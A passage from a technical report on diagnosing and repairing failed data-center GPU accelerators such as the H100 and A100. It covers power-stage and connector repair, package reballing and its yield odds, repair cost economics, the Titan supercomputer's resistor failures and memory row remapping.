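The team also trained versions of the model, each on one kind of evidence. For H100 machines, the version that used only diagnostic tests scored 0.97 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines precision and recall, the same as the version that used all 13 kinds. The version that used only Xid messages from the driver scored 0.06, because many faults don't produce one. An owner with the logs but no good tests therefore has a poor chance of finding the faulty unit.

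HardwareDx diagnoses faults only down to the replaceable unit, so it can identify a faulty accelerator but not the power stage that failed on its board. Google can then fit another module, but a repairer still has to find the failed component. An independent workshop would also struggle to copy the system, because Wen and colleagues had 81,015 H100 repair histories to train on and can't release them. The larger Shenzhen firm would need more than 13 years to collect as many at its claimed maximum of 500 repairs a month.

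### Finding the fault on the board

Bench work starts with a visual inspection for burnt, cracked or missing parts, but this may not reveal all the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Troublesome 16-pin connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* describes an H200 card in which the YouTube repairer northwestrepair found bent power connector pins. northwestrepair replaced the pins, but the card still wouldn't start because of a short circuit elsewhere on the board.

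With the power off, the technician then measures the resistance between ground and each power rail, the wiring that carries one supply voltage. If a capacitor or transistor fails and gives the current a direct path to ground, the resistance falls. Repair Wiki's *Nvidia Turing GPU Diagnosing Guide*, written for RTX 20-series gaming cards, lists several thousand ohms or more as healthy for the 12-volt input and treats less than 50 ohms as a short.

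The normal values for an H100 will differ. The best reference is a healthy module of the same model, so workshops that see many of them have an advantage. Circuit diagrams also help, and some have leaked. niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS* used leaked A100 diagrams to examine the CMP 170HX, an NVIDIA card for mining cryptocurrency. It found that the card's board is almost identical to that of the 40-gigabyte A100 card, but not to those of the 80-gigabyte or SXM versions.

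Even in a healthy GPU, the rail that feeds the die has such low resistance to ground that it resembles a short, so measuring it is of little use. Repair Wiki recommends measuring the resistance between that rail and the 12-volt input instead. A low reading there could mean that a failed power stage has connected the two, and the die may have received far more than the roughly one volt it needs.

If there is no short, the technician turns on the power and checks which voltages appear. On the RTX 20 series, the rails start in a fixed order: 5 volts, 1.8 volts, the die's supply, then the memory's. If one fails to start, all the later ones stay off, so the technician investigates the first missing voltage.

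A technician can locate a short by the heat it produces. The technician connects a bench power supply to the shorted rail, sets it to no more than the rail's normal voltage, and limits the current. Most of the current flows through the failed part, which warms up and appears as a bright spot on a thermal camera. If the bright spot is the GPU itself, the GPU is the source of the short, according to Repair Wiki. On an H100, the fault would then be inside the package, where board-level repair can't reach it.

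Replacing a shorted part may not save the module. Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation* describes a gaming card in which a failed transistor had sent 12 volts into the memory. Removing the transistor cleared the short on the 12-volt input, but the memory rail remained shorted. The repairer took off some memory chips, injected current again and found that more were dead. A similar failure on an H100 could destroy memory stacks that a workshop can't replace, so a burnt power stage is a cheap repair only if the package has survived.

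The thermal camera finds shorts but not breaks, because a cracked solder joint may carry no current and stay cold. The joints under the package are also hidden, so repairers X-ray them. Ensei's *Datacenter GPU Repair* page claims that its technicians use X-rays to find joints cracked by repeated heating and cooling. X-rays clearly show missing, misshapen or merged solder balls, but a hairline crack is easy to miss. X-rays also can't show whether a memory cell or a circuit in the die works.

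Technicians usually diagnose a faulty die by elimination. Under Repair Wiki's procedure, they blame the die only after checking the power rails, memory, firmware chip and a few small parts. Occasionally the logs give more direct evidence. Exxact replaced an H200 that reported Xid 143, didn't complete its start-up sequence and returned bad values from its internal registers.

### Which faults are worth repairing

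Tom's Hardware has published a list of faults that workshops can and can't fix. The list is informed inference, qualified with "probably" at the important points. The likely faults it lists include worn fans, dried thermal paste, damaged connector pins, failed power parts and cracked solder joints, many of them repairable. It classes a cracked die, or an interposer whose layers have separated, as fatal and relatively rare, but gives no failure counts.

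The table below combines that list with the evidence above. Nobody has published success rates by fault, so the last column is a judgment based mainly on how invasive the repair is.

| Symptom | Likely part | Level of repair | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program crashes but the GPU passes every test | Software | None | Good |
| GPUs vanish and return after a power cycle | Retimers or their firmware | Firmware update, or a new baseboard | Good if the owner can get the firmware |
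| Two GPUs on the same PCIe chain are missing | Shared cable, adapter or switch | Field-replaceable unit | Good |
| GPU overheats and slows down | Fan, blocked airflow or dried thermal paste | Field-replaceable unit, or cleaning and new paste | Good |
| NVLink errors follow the module | Connector pins, or circuits in the die | Board-level for the pins | Good for pins, poor for the die |
| Module won't start and an input rail is shorted | Capacitor or power stage | Board-level | Fair to good if the package survived |
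| Module fails as it warms up and X-rays show bad joints | Solder balls under the package | Board-level (reballing) | Uncertain, since the heat can damage memory |
| Memory errors continue after the GPU has used its spare rows | Memory stack | Package-level | Poor |
| Module still won't start in a good server, although its rails and firmware are normal | Die or wiring inside the package | Package-level | Very poor |
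| Cracked die or separated interposer | Package | None | Use for parts |

### The cost of a recovered accelerator

Suppose a workshop charges $350 for every diagnosis and $5,000 for a repair, but only if the repair succeeds. If half the repairs succeed, the owner pays for two diagnoses and one repair for each accelerator recovered:

$350 ÷ 0.5 + $5,000 = $5,700

The fees follow Ensei's terms, with the repair at the middle of its price range. The 50% success rate is an assumption. The next table shows how the cost changes with that rate, and what it would be if the workshop charged the full $5,350 for every attempt.

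| Success rate | Cost per recovered unit, repair fee due only on success | Cost per recovered unit, full fee due on every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8,500 | $53,500 |
| 25% | $6,400 | $21,400 |
| 50% | $5,700 | $10,700 |
| 80% | about $5,440 | about $6,690 |

If a replacement H100 costs $25,000, an owner who pays only for successful repairs risks $350 for the chance to save $20,000, so sending the module in is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1.75%. An owner who pays for every attempt needs a chance above 21%. Below that, it is better to scrap the module or sell it for parts.

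These calculations assume that a repaired module is as good as a replacement, which is generous to repair. At $5,700, a repaired module costs 23% as much as a $25,000 replacement, so it has to last at least 23% as long to be the better buy. If the replacement would run for three years, the repaired module has to last a little over eight months, well beyond Ensei's 90-day guarantee. Repair may be faster, though. Ensei promises to return a module in one to two weeks and estimates that buying another takes two to eight weeks, but it has an interest in making purchase look slow.

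### When the owner can't buy a replacement

The $25,000 ceiling on repair spending applies only if the owner can buy a replacement. An owner in China might fall back on the H20, which cost about $17,400 per accelerator in July 2025, based on the server price BNN Bloomberg published. That price sets a new ceiling for owners who run trained models, but it is less relevant to those who train large ones.

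If an owner has no substitute for an accelerator, repairing it is worth at most the value of the computing it would still do. A truly isolated site would also have to employ its own technicians and pay them whether or not a repair succeeded, so the last column of the table is the better guide to its costs. At a 10% success rate, each recovered accelerator costs $53,500. An isolated owner should pay that if the accelerator's remaining work is worth more, even though an owner who could buy an H100 for $25,000 would not.

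Spare parts and technicians' time may run out before money does, however, and the aim is then to get as many working accelerators from them as possible. Suppose a dead module has a 10% chance of repair, but its parts would let technicians attempt two other repairs with an 80% chance each. Attempting to repair the module yields 0.1 working accelerators on average, while stripping it yields 1.6, so an isolated owner should strip it. If no other module needs its parts, the owner should keep it whole until technicians have time to attempt the difficult repair.

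A wrong diagnosis also does more harm to an isolated owner. Exxact links 19 of its tickets to returns in which testing found no fault. A customer under warranty who returns a healthy GPU loses some time, but an isolated owner who strips one for parts permanently loses a working accelerator. Before dismantling anything, that owner should test the module in a second server, even if this puts that server out of use for a day.

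## Replacing power components, connectors and damaged board wiring

A module can stop working because a part worth a few dollars has failed on the board around the package, even if the package is fine. Many of these parts are in the power circuits.

### How a module makes hundreds of amperes

Power equals voltage times current, so a die that draws 500 watts at 0.8 volts needs 500 ÷ 0.8 = 625 amperes. If 20 parallel power stages share that current equally, each carries about 31 amperes.

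A power stage contains two switches that alternate hundreds of thousands of times a second. One connects the stage's output to the supply voltage and the other connects it to ground. An inductor, which is a coil that resists changes in current, and capacitors, which store charge, smooth the pulses into a steady low voltage. That voltage depends on the fraction of the time that the first switch is on, which is about a fifteenth to make 0.8 volts from 12. A controller chip measures the output voltage, adjusts the timing and staggers the stages so that they don't all draw current at once.

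The conversion happens right beside the package because wiring wastes power in proportion to the square of the current. *Energizing AI* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) calculates that a 700-watt GPU running at 0.8 volts needs 875 amperes. The same power takes about 58 amperes at 12 volts and less than 15 at 48 volts. Going from 12 to 48 volts cuts the loss in a given wire to a sixteenth.

Leaked diagrams show that the 40-gigabyte A100 card takes 12 volts from its slot and from an eight-pin power connector. The repairer niconiconi used them to fix a CMP 170HX, a mining card with almost the same board. NVIDIA's socketed modules began moving to 48 volts with a 2018 version of the V100, the A100's predecessor, so the H100's SXM5 module probably also takes about 48 volts.

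According to Tom's Hardware, the SXM5 board has 29 inductors with two power stages each and three with one, or 61 stages in total. If the stages shared the full 700 watts equally at 0.8 volts, each would carry about 14 amperes. This is only an average, because some stages feed the memory and other circuits. There seems to be no public count of the A100's power stages.

Designers fit more power stages than the average current requires, to keep them cool and to cope with surges. TechPowerUp's *ASUS GeForce RTX 3080 12 GB STRIX OC Review* lists 18 stages for that gaming card's GPU, each rated at 70 amperes, for a total of 1,260 amperes. NVIDIA's CMP 170HX uses the A100's board with some stages and their inductors left off, and its GPU still runs. A workshop without spares might therefore be able to remove a dead stage, leave its place empty and run the module at a lower power limit. The controller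 would probably need new settings for fewer stages, and nobody seems to have published a test of this repair on an A100 or H100.

### How one failed switch can destroy the package

The dangerous failure occurs when a stage's first switch sticks on. The supply then stays connected to the die through the inductor, and a die built for one volt may receive 12. The working stages can't protect the die because all the stages feed the same rail. The controller can shut the other stages down and a fuse may blow, but the die can be destroyed before either happens.

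The closest documented case is the RTX 4090 whose memory was destroyed by a failed transistor. A well-documented case of a GPU die destroyed in the same way is hard to find. According to the leaked diagrams, the A100's memory stacks get their power from the same kind of circuit as the die, so they face the same risk. A technician should therefore check the package before fitting any new part.

### Replacing a shorted power stage

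Parallel stages share an input and an output, so a short in one makes all of them look shorted. After using a thermal camera to find the stage that is likely at fault, the technician removes that stage and measures the rail's resistance again. If the resistance returns to normal, that stage was causing the short. If it stays low, something else is shorted too.

Removing a chip is difficult because modern computer cards often have 8 to 12 layers of wiring, including wide sheets of copper that draw heat away from the joint. niconiconi, who had no preheater, had to blow air at 420 °C on the CMP 170HX for two minutes before any chip would come off. Another round risked lifting the copper pads from the board. A preheater warms the whole board from below, so the hot-air gun has to add less heat and the board is less likely to warp. The SXM5 board carries much larger currents and presumably has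 more copper, so a preheater is close to essential. The technician also has to shield the package and the neighboring parts from the hot air.

After removing the chip, the technician soaks up the old solder with copper braid, cleans away the flux and uses a microscope to check for torn pads. Many power chips have no legs, only flat pads on the underside that a soldering iron can't reach. To attach these, niconiconi coats the pads on both the chip and the board with fresh solder, then heats the board until the two join.

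A replacement power stage has to match the original's current rating, footprint and control signals, and it has to report current and temperature to the controller in the same way. The safest choice is the identical part number, either new or from a donor unit.

A bad solder joint can do more damage than the original fault. A voltage regulator measures its output through a feedback pin, and if that pin isn't connected, the regulator detects no output and drives the voltage as high as it can. niconiconi was replacing a regulator that makes 3.3 volts from 5, so one bad joint could have put 5 volts on nearly all the card's 3.3-volt logic chips. To test the joints safely, niconiconi temporarily changed one resistor to set the regulator's output to 1.8 volts, and supplied it with only 3.3 volts. When the output measured 1.8 volts, niconiconi put the original resistor back.

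For a power stage, the equivalent precaution is to measure the rail again for solder bridges, then apply power from a bench supply with a low current limit. If a short remains, the supply limits the current, so the new part may survive. The module goes back into a server only after these checks, since the server can supply enough current for a test under load.

Similar work now pays on server memory because AI demand has made it so expensive. Labor costs a couple of hundred dollars, while a memory stick costs several thousand. Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends two-stick $16,000 DDR5 memory kit to repair shop* described work on two server sticks, of 128 and 256 gigabytes, in October 2026 by northwestrepair, the YouTube repairer who had worked on the H200 with bent pins. A DDR5 stick carries its own power chip, and the repairer revived a dead stick by reheating its solder joints with hot air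 and fitting a new power chip. One success in a video doesn't show how often the repair works. Accelerator servers also need ordinary memory, so a site cut off from supply would have to keep that running too.

### Capacitors, fuses and fans

A cracked ceramic capacitor can short a rail to ground. Small ones are easy to replace, but if a workshop has no spare, the module will often run with the cracked one removed, because a rail usually has many in parallel. The voltage will then be slightly less steady.

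A blown fuse is usually the result of another fault, so the technician looks for a short before replacing the fuse. Bridging it with wire would get the module running, but nothing would cut the current the next time a power stage shorted.

Most data-center accelerators have no fans of their own and rely on the server's. NVIDIA (2024) tells DGX A100 technicians to identify the failed fan module by its light or in the server's management software. A dead fan is worth replacing promptly, because a hot GPU draws more power, which heats it further. When niconiconi briefly ran the CMP 170HX with no coolant in its water block, the card's idle power rose from about 40 watts to 60 as it warmed to 80 °C.

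### Connectors, broken traces and bent boards

Bent pins and oxidized contacts are among the easier faults to repair. A technician can straighten a slightly bent pin under a microscope and remove oxidation with alcohol or contact cleaner. Leaving oxidation on a power contact is risky because the added resistance makes the connector heat up when current flows. The matching socket on the baseboard also needs checking, since a faulty one may damage the next module.

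If a pin has broken, the whole connector usually has to be replaced. On an SXM module, the connector has many fine contacts in a plastic body, which must withstand the heat of soldering and line up exactly with the baseboard's socket. Replacements are also hard to find. TechPowerUp (2022) noted that the H100's connectors, which also deliver its power, have a different layout from the A100's. A dead A100 therefore can't supply connectors for an H100.

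Heat, bending or a slipped tool can break a trace, one of the thin copper lines that connect parts on the board. niconiconi repaired a CMP 170HX with a broken trace, and probably caused the break. The card had run for about an hour after niconiconi fitted the water block, then the computer stopped detecting it. Its 5-volt converter kept failing to start because the 3.3-volt regulator downstream had shorted internally. niconiconi replaced both chips, but the 3.3-volt rail stayed off.

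The new regulator wasn't receiving its start signal, apparently because niconiconi had broken the connection while removing a tiny resistor or one of the chips. The leaked diagrams showed that another chip on the board received the same signal, so niconiconi ran a thin enameled wire from that chip to the regulator. The remaining voltages came up and the computer detected the GPU again. niconiconi had electronics experience but had never repaired a graphics card, and considered the job impossible without the diagrams.

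That wire carried a simple on-or-off signal, which is the easiest case. A wire that replaces a power trace has to be thick enough for the current. PCIe and NVLink traces carry billions of bits a second and depend on precise spacing, so a loose wire across a break would probably distort the signal. A break in an inner layer is even harder to repair, unless the technician can reach both ends of the trace from the surface.

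Physical damage can look worse than it is. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5060 Ti survives car crash after being bent in half* describes a gaming card whose circuit board was short enough to avoid most of the bend. Brother Zhang, a repairer in China, found no shorts on the power rails, and the bare board started, but it crashed whenever Zhang installed drivers. After Zhang resoldered the memory chip nearest the bend and checked for new shorts, the card passed a repeated graphics test at about 92% of its power limit. Bending an H100 would strain the joints under its much larger package.

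### Which parts a workshop can buy

Replacing an ordinary component mostly means reading its markings and ordering a match. The table relies partly on judgment because NVIDIA doesn't publish a parts list for its modules.

| Part | Where a workshop can get it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resistors, capacitors, fuses and simple logic chips | Catalog, many makers | Knowing the value of a burnt part |
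| Small converters, such as the MP1475 that makes 5 volts on the A100 card | Catalog | Few |
| Power stages | Catalog for many older types | Newer types may have no public data |
| Power controllers | Catalog or donor unit | A blank chip may lack the module's settings |
| The A100 card's 3.3-volt regulator | Specialist sellers or donor unit | Full data sheet is confidential |
| SXM connectors | Mostly donor units | Layout differs between generations |
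| The bare circuit board | Donor units only | Specific to one model |

A workshop should identify parts from the board itself before ordering, because published accounts can be wrong about a particular model. Patel and colleagues report that the entire A100 line used Vicor power parts, but the diagrams for the 40-gigabyte card show controllers from Monolithic Power Systems.

Newer parts can be harder to substitute. TechPowerUp's *MSI GeForce RTX 5090 Suprim SOC Review* found a power stage so new that the reviewer didn't know its current rating. Manufacturers are also combining parts. Electronic Design's *Multiphase Power Module Supplies AI from Beneath the Board* describes a module from the German chipmaker Infineon that packs four power stages, an inductor and capacitors into a block of 10 by 9 by 5 millimetres. If one switch fails, the technician has to replace all four stages. The module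 sits on the far side of the board, directly under the processor, so replacing it means heating the area right beneath the processor package.

### The resistors that disabled Titan's GPUs

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the clearest case of a cheap part disabling expensive accelerators. It had 18,688 NVIDIA K20X GPUs, one in each node. In its early years it had about one failure a week, fewer than its operators had expected. Failures began to climb in the second half of 2015, and at the worst point Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*.

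The cause was a resistor on the GPU's circuit board that lacked protection against sulfur. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that silver sulfide formed on the resistor and eventually broke the circuit. A current through the resistor was enough to cause this, even if the GPU wasn't working. The damage was permanent, and Oak Ridge replaced the entire module.

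By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs, just over half the total. It couldn't replace them all because NVIDIA had stopped making the K20X. NVIDIA helped choose which GPUs to replace, using a model based on their age, location and exposure to heat. At the height of the problem, the model predicted more than 90% of the failures.

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation and found that reliability depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed heat. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the research, of the same title, confirms that silver sulfide corrosion of a resistor caused the failures that began in 2016.

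On Titan, a board fault could also look like a memory fault. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, studied 19,319 GPUs from the older batch. Of these, 1,127 failed by losing contact with the computer and 3,093 with memory errors too large to correct, together 22% of the batch. Both were typical signs of the bad resistor. Today's accelerators report lost contact as Xid 79 and uncorrectable memory errors as Xid 48, so a technician who gets an Xid 48 should check the board before blaming the memory. The resistor may not explain every case, because the memory failures came in two waves, which Min and colleagues take as a hint of two separate causes.

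Zimmer and colleagues wrote that the faulty part "could not be easily repaired", but Oak Ridge could still get thousands of replacement modules. An isolated owner would have had to try changing the resistors. When every board shares a defect, a technician who has diagnosed it once knows which part to change on the rest and can do it before they fail. Sulfur-resistant resistors are catalog items, so skilled labor would be the main constraint. At an optimistic one hour per board, one technician would need almost five years to rework 9,500 boards.

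## Removing and resoldering the whole GPU package

The solder joints under a GPU package can crack because the package and the board expand by different amounts whenever the GPU warms up. The joints at the corners bear the most strain. A technician can't reach cracked joints while the package is on the board, so the usual remedy is to remove the package and reball it.

The other reason to remove a package is that its board is beyond repair. Technicians can move a working package to a good board whose own package has failed, as some Chinese workshops already do with gaming GPUs.

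Chip makers generally advise against putting a removed package back. Analog Devices' *AN-1448*, a guide to replacing packages of this type, tells technicians not to reuse any part removed from a board. Lattice Semiconductor's *Solder Reflow Guide for Surface Mount Devices* (2023) states that reballing voids a package's original specifications. Using a new package is sensible for a customer who can buy one, but the owner of a failed H100 usually can't buy its package separately.

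### The steps in order

The technician removes the heat sink, cleans off the thermal paste and dries the module in an oven. Plastic packages absorb moisture from the air, which expands fast enough at soldering temperatures to crack the package or separate its layers. Analog Devices recommends baking the board for at least four hours at 125 °C, if its other parts can withstand that. Thicker packages take longer to dry. IPC/JEDEC's *Standard for Handling, Packing, Shipping and Use of Moisture/Reflow Sensitive Surface Mount* (1999), an early edition of the industry's rules, sets 48 hours at 125 °C for packages up to 4 millimetres thick, and the H100's package is 5.5 millimetres thick. SMT Magazine (2016) warns that stopping early can be worse than not baking at all, because the heat first drives moisture toward the center of the package.

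The technician then preheats the whole board from below, as when replacing a power stage, here to about 150 °C. An SXM module's connectors are on the underside, facing the heater. They survived soldering at the factory, so 150 °C probably won't harm them, but they may make it harder to heat the board evenly.

A nozzle about the size of the package then blows hot gas from above until every joint melts. Lead-free solder melts at 217 °C. Czaplicki's *Advanced Rework Technology and Processes for Next Generation Large Area Arrays* gives the industry's targets: joints at 235 °C, less than 10 °C between the hottest and coolest joints, and 60 to 90 seconds with the solder molten. The top of the package must stay below a limit of 245 to 260 °C, depending on the package's size. Under the size classes in Lattice's guide, a package as big as the H100's has the lowest limit, 245 °C, which is only 10 °C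 above the joint target.

Once the solder has melted, a suction cup lifts the package off. Analog Devices limits the suction so that the cup can't pull the package up before all the joints are liquid. Pulling too early could tear copper pads off the board.

Old solder remains on both the board and the package. Most technicians soak it up with copper braid and a soldering iron. Czaplicki, whose employer makes rework machines, calls this a "stone age" practice because it can lift pads or damage the protective coating between them. Coating damage is harder to see than a lifted pad. The alternative is to remove the solder with a heated vacuum nozzle held just above the surface. An international standard for reballing also discourages braid, according to *IEC/TS 62647-4 Re-balling Standard* (2016), a slide presentation from the US Defense Logistics Agency.

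To attach new solder balls, the technician coats the package's pads with flux to remove oxide, then covers them with a stencil, a thin sheet with a hole for each pad. The technician drops a ready-made ball into each hole and heats the package until the balls fuse to the pads. *Rework and Reball Challenges for Wafer Level Packages* (Cummings and Dobriyal, 2017) lists two other methods: preforms, which hold the balls in the right pattern, and machines that jet solder onto the pads with a laser.

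The technician then lines the package up with the board, using optics that superimpose an image of the balls on an image of the pads. Analog Devices allows an error of up to half a pad's width, because molten solder tends to pull the package into place. AMD's *Versal Adaptive SoC Packaging and Pinouts Architecture Manual* (2025) advises against placing packages by hand and puts the typical accuracy of a machine at 50 micrometres.

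Soldering the package back on needs a controlled temperature profile. For lead-free solder, Lattice specifies one to two minutes between 150 and 200 °C, a rise of at most 3 °C a second to the peak, and cooling at no more than 6 °C a second. The machine settings that produce this profile differ from board to board, so technicians find them by attaching temperature sensors to a trial board, sometimes through holes drilled under the package. For an H100, a workshop has to use up a dead module as the trial board.

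Finally, the technician X-rays the joints for merged or misplaced solder balls and tests the module electrically. The electrical test is essential because, according to SMT007 Magazine, X-rays can miss head-in-pillow defects, in which a ball rests in the solder below without fusing with it. Such a joint may conduct at first and fail later.

### Why large packages are harder

Heating a large package evenly is difficult. Czaplicki tested a 114-millimetre package, about twice as wide as an H100's, with 10,000 solder balls. With the gas heater at 495 °C, the joints reached 235 to 241 °C, but the top of the package reached 260 °C. Czaplicki's team then modified the machine to blow a fifth more gas, which let them turn the heater down to 350 °C. The joints reached the same temperatures, while the top reached only 250 °C, which would still be too hot for an H100. An H100's board would also need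 more heat than the test board, because it has internal copper layers and the test board had none.

Large packages also bend more. Silicon expands less than the base beneath it, so the package bends as it heats. Solder balls lose contact where the package lifts away from the board, and neighboring balls can merge where it presses closer. More silicon makes the bending worse, according to the IEEE Electronics Packaging Society's *Importance of Integrated Electrical and Thermo Mechanical Co-optimization for Future Package Designs*, and the H100's package contains a lot of silicon.

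A bend about as thick as a sheet of paper can cause defective solder joints. SMT007 Magazine describes a package that bent by 0.18 millimetres during soldering and had many head-in-pillow defects. The limit set by JEDEC, a standards body for the chip industry, is 0.14 millimetres. There seems to be no public figure for how much the H100 package bends.

According to I-Connect007, technicians can reduce the bending by heating and cooling more slowly, matching the nozzle to the package, and using a bottom heater with separately controlled zones. But cooling too slowly leaves a coarse grain in the solder.

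A workshop might also attach the new balls with tin-lead solder, which melts at 183 °C. Removing the package would still take the full lead-free temperature, but both later heatings could peak at about 210 °C. The lower peak might also reduce warping, since large server packages bent least at 200 to 220 °C in experiments published by CircuitNet, though this is an inference from other packages. Tin-lead joints might not last as long under a hot GPU.

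Underfill also makes a package harder to remove. Some manufacturers run this resin between the package and the board to strengthen the joints, and it still holds after the solder has melted. SMT007 Magazine's *Knocking Down the Bone Pile* explains that technicians usually heat the package and twist it to break the bond. This can pull pads off the board, and the softened resin can push molten solder out of place. Solvents can also soften the resin, but they don't easily reach the middle and may damage other parts. The remaining methods, burning the package away with a laser or grinding it off with a milling machine, can save the board but destroy the package, which is worth far more.

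### What repeated heating does

IPC/JEDEC's 1999 standard allows a package three passes through soldering heat before the user has to consult the supplier. NurAiman_M_Intel, an Intel employee answering a customer on a forum, explained that two passes are for soldering both sides of a board and the third is for removing or reworking the part. Reballing adds three passes, because the package gets hot when it comes off the board, when the new balls go on and when it goes back on the board. With the one or two passes from the original assembly, a reballed package has been through four or five.

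AMD's *"Vega 10" Databook* (2017) gives the same limit of three. Vega 10 is a useful comparison for the H100 because both GPUs have high-bandwidth memory inside the package.

Ordinary packages can survive more than three heatings. Dennehy studied packages of one type that had been reballed up to ten times, and cites evidence that packages with solder balls are generally very robust. Another study, summarized by CircuitNet, found that reballed joints were as strong as before. It also found no excessive growth in the layer of tin-copper compound that forms where solder meets a pad. This layer is brittle and thickens with heat.

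These results are reassuring about the new balls but much less reassuring about the joints inside an H100's package. *ATMPlace* (2025), a paper on chip layout, describes the usual structure: tiny solder bumps connect the chips to the interposer, larger ones connect the interposer to the base, and epoxy fills the gaps. Heating the package strains all of these. The bumps at the edge of the interposer are the most likely to deform or crack, according to *Floorplet* (2023). Replacing the balls under the package won't repair a broken bump inside it.

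### The odds of thousands of good joints

Reballing has to produce thousands of good joints at once. At a spacing of one millimetre, a package of the H100's size has room for about 3,000 balls. If each joint has a probability p of being bad, and the defects are independent, the chance that all n joints are good is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the result for 3,000 joints.

| Defective joints | Packages with every joint good |
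|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

A technician who gets 9,999 joints in 10,000 right will still fail with about one package in four. Retrying the failures once would raise the share of packages successfully resoldered to 93% if the odds stayed the same, but each retry requires three more heatings.

The best measurements come from *Investigation of the Manufacturing Challenges of 2577 I/O Flip Chip Ball Grid*, a 2004 study by Cipielewski and Meilunas of a package 52.5 millimetres across with 2,577 balls. They soldered 66 of these packages to test boards and found one defect, a bridge between balls. At that rate, about 0.6 defects per 100,000 joints, 98% of packages with 3,000 joints would have no defects.

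The team then removed packages from 20 positions and cleaned half the positions with braid and half with a vacuum nozzle. Neither method damaged a pad. They soldered on 15 new packages and five reballed ones, and all 20 worked.

They then put original and reworked assemblies through repeated cycles between 0 and 100 °C. One reworked package failed after 748 cycles because a ball had never bonded fully to its pad, probably for lack of flux. It had passed every earlier inspection. Counting that joint, the rework produced about two defects per 100,000 joints. At that rate, a package with 3,000 joints would have a 94% chance of having no defects. The other packages lasted more than 3,000 cycles, and rework made little difference to their typical life.

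The test conditions were favorable. The packages contained dummy chips, so the test checked only the connections, and the tin-lead solder needed a peak of only about 210 °C. The packages also had an internal layer of copper and Invar, an alloy that barely expands, and bent by only 0.06 millimetres. Even so, the team had to modify one of its machines because the center of the package got much hotter than the corners. The sample was also small. A method that works 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, and one that works 55% of the time has about the same chance of succeeding on all five reballed packages.

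The calculation is too pessimistic for two reasons. Warping tends to spoil several joints in the same corner, so a given number of defects affects fewer packages than if they were scattered at random. Many balls also carry power or ground in parallel, so a module may still run with one of them disconnected.

It is too optimistic because it leaves out damage inside the package. If each heating had a 5% chance of breaking something there, 86% of packages would still be intact after three heatings, and a soldering yield of 97% would give an overall success rate of 83%. The 5% is only an illustration, since there seems to be no published figure for an A100 or H100.

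### What happened on the bench

Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery* is the most detailed public account of a difficult reball. The gaming card had a cracked board and produced no picture. A diagnostic program flagged one memory chip, so the YouTube repairer northwestrepair reballed it, and the picture came back. Then the fans went to full speed and the computer stopped detecting the card.

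To rule out bad joints under the GPU, northwestrepair reballed it too. Afterwards the memory's power rail had a new short circuit, probably because of thermal expansion. The short was in the memory chip from the first repair. Replacing that chip cleared the short, but the computer still couldn't detect the card.

The heat had probably worsened the crack and cut traces inside the board. northwestrepair ran one wire to restart half of the power circuits and another to restore a signal that PCIe needed. The card then worked, but the same faults returned when northwestrepair reassembled it. After a third wire, it passed benchmarks and ran games. Reballing the GPU had not fixed anything and may have been unnecessary.

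Reballing can't repair a burnt die. It would have been pointless for the RTX 4090 whose memory was destroyed by a failed transistor, because the GPU also had internal shorts. The Tom's Hardware headline blamed buried traces, but the article attributes the damage to the transistor. The card had been modified and had 48 gigabytes of memory, and its owner had already tried to fix it by forcing 21 volts into it. Nasir, in *GPU surgeon attempts to rescue fatally bent RTX 4090*, describes a second RTX 4090 in which a failed transistor sent 12 volts through the GPU.

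When a board is damaged in its inner layers, moving the GPU to another board makes more sense than reballing it on the same one. Digital Trends reported that the repair shop NorthridgeFix received 19 broken RTX 4090s and judged most of them impractical to repair because their boards had cracked. A crack can cut traces in many of the board's 12 to 15 layers. If the GPUs still worked, a workshop with spare boards could have reused them.

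Much of this experience applies to data-center modules, including the order of the steps, the need to heat the board from below and the danger of making a crack worse. The main difference is that during rework, an H100's memory stacks are heated every time the GPU is, and a shorted stack is much harder to replace than the RTX 5090's memory chip was.

When Ensei finds cracked joints in an H100 or H200, it says it either reballs the package or remelts the joints in place. Remelting takes one heating instead of three, but dirt or oxide in an old crack can stop the solder from joining properly. Neither Ensei nor the Shenzhen firms give a success rate for this or their other repairs.

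A workshop could measure the risk by reballing worn but working A100s and running the same memory tests before and after. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, and the workshop would lose several working accelerators if it went badly.

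## Memory faults and whether high-bandwidth memory can be replaced

Reballing replaces the solder joints under an accelerator's package but can't repair a fault in the memory stacks inside it. Most memory faults don't need a technician, because the A100 and H100 can switch to spare memory. Faults that use up the spares or disable a large part of a stack are harder to fix.

### How an accelerator repairs its own memory

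The memory stores check bits alongside the data, which let the hardware correct one wrong bit in a group and detect, but not correct, two. *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping*, Roark's guide for customers of the cloud company Crusoe, attributes cell faults to manufacturing variation, electrical wear or cosmic rays. A cosmic ray may flip a bit once in a healthy cell, but a worn cell is likely to fail again.

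When the hardware finds a memory error that it can't correct, the driver stops the program that was using the bad memory so that wrong data doesn't spread, which is called error containment. The driver also marks the page, the block of memory around the error, as unusable. Other programs carry on, and new ones can start without touching that page. On the V100 and earlier GPUs, such an error affected every program running at the time, according to NVIDIA's guide to memory errors (2022).

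The permanent repair is row remapping. A memory stack contains many banks, each with rows of cells and a few spare rows. The driver records the bad row in the InfoROM, a small storage chip on the module's circuit board, and logs Xid 63. At the next reset, a spare row replaces the bad one and the page becomes usable again, so the GPU loses no capacity. Roark warns that resetting a rented virtual machine isn't enough and that Crusoe has to switch the whole server off and on.

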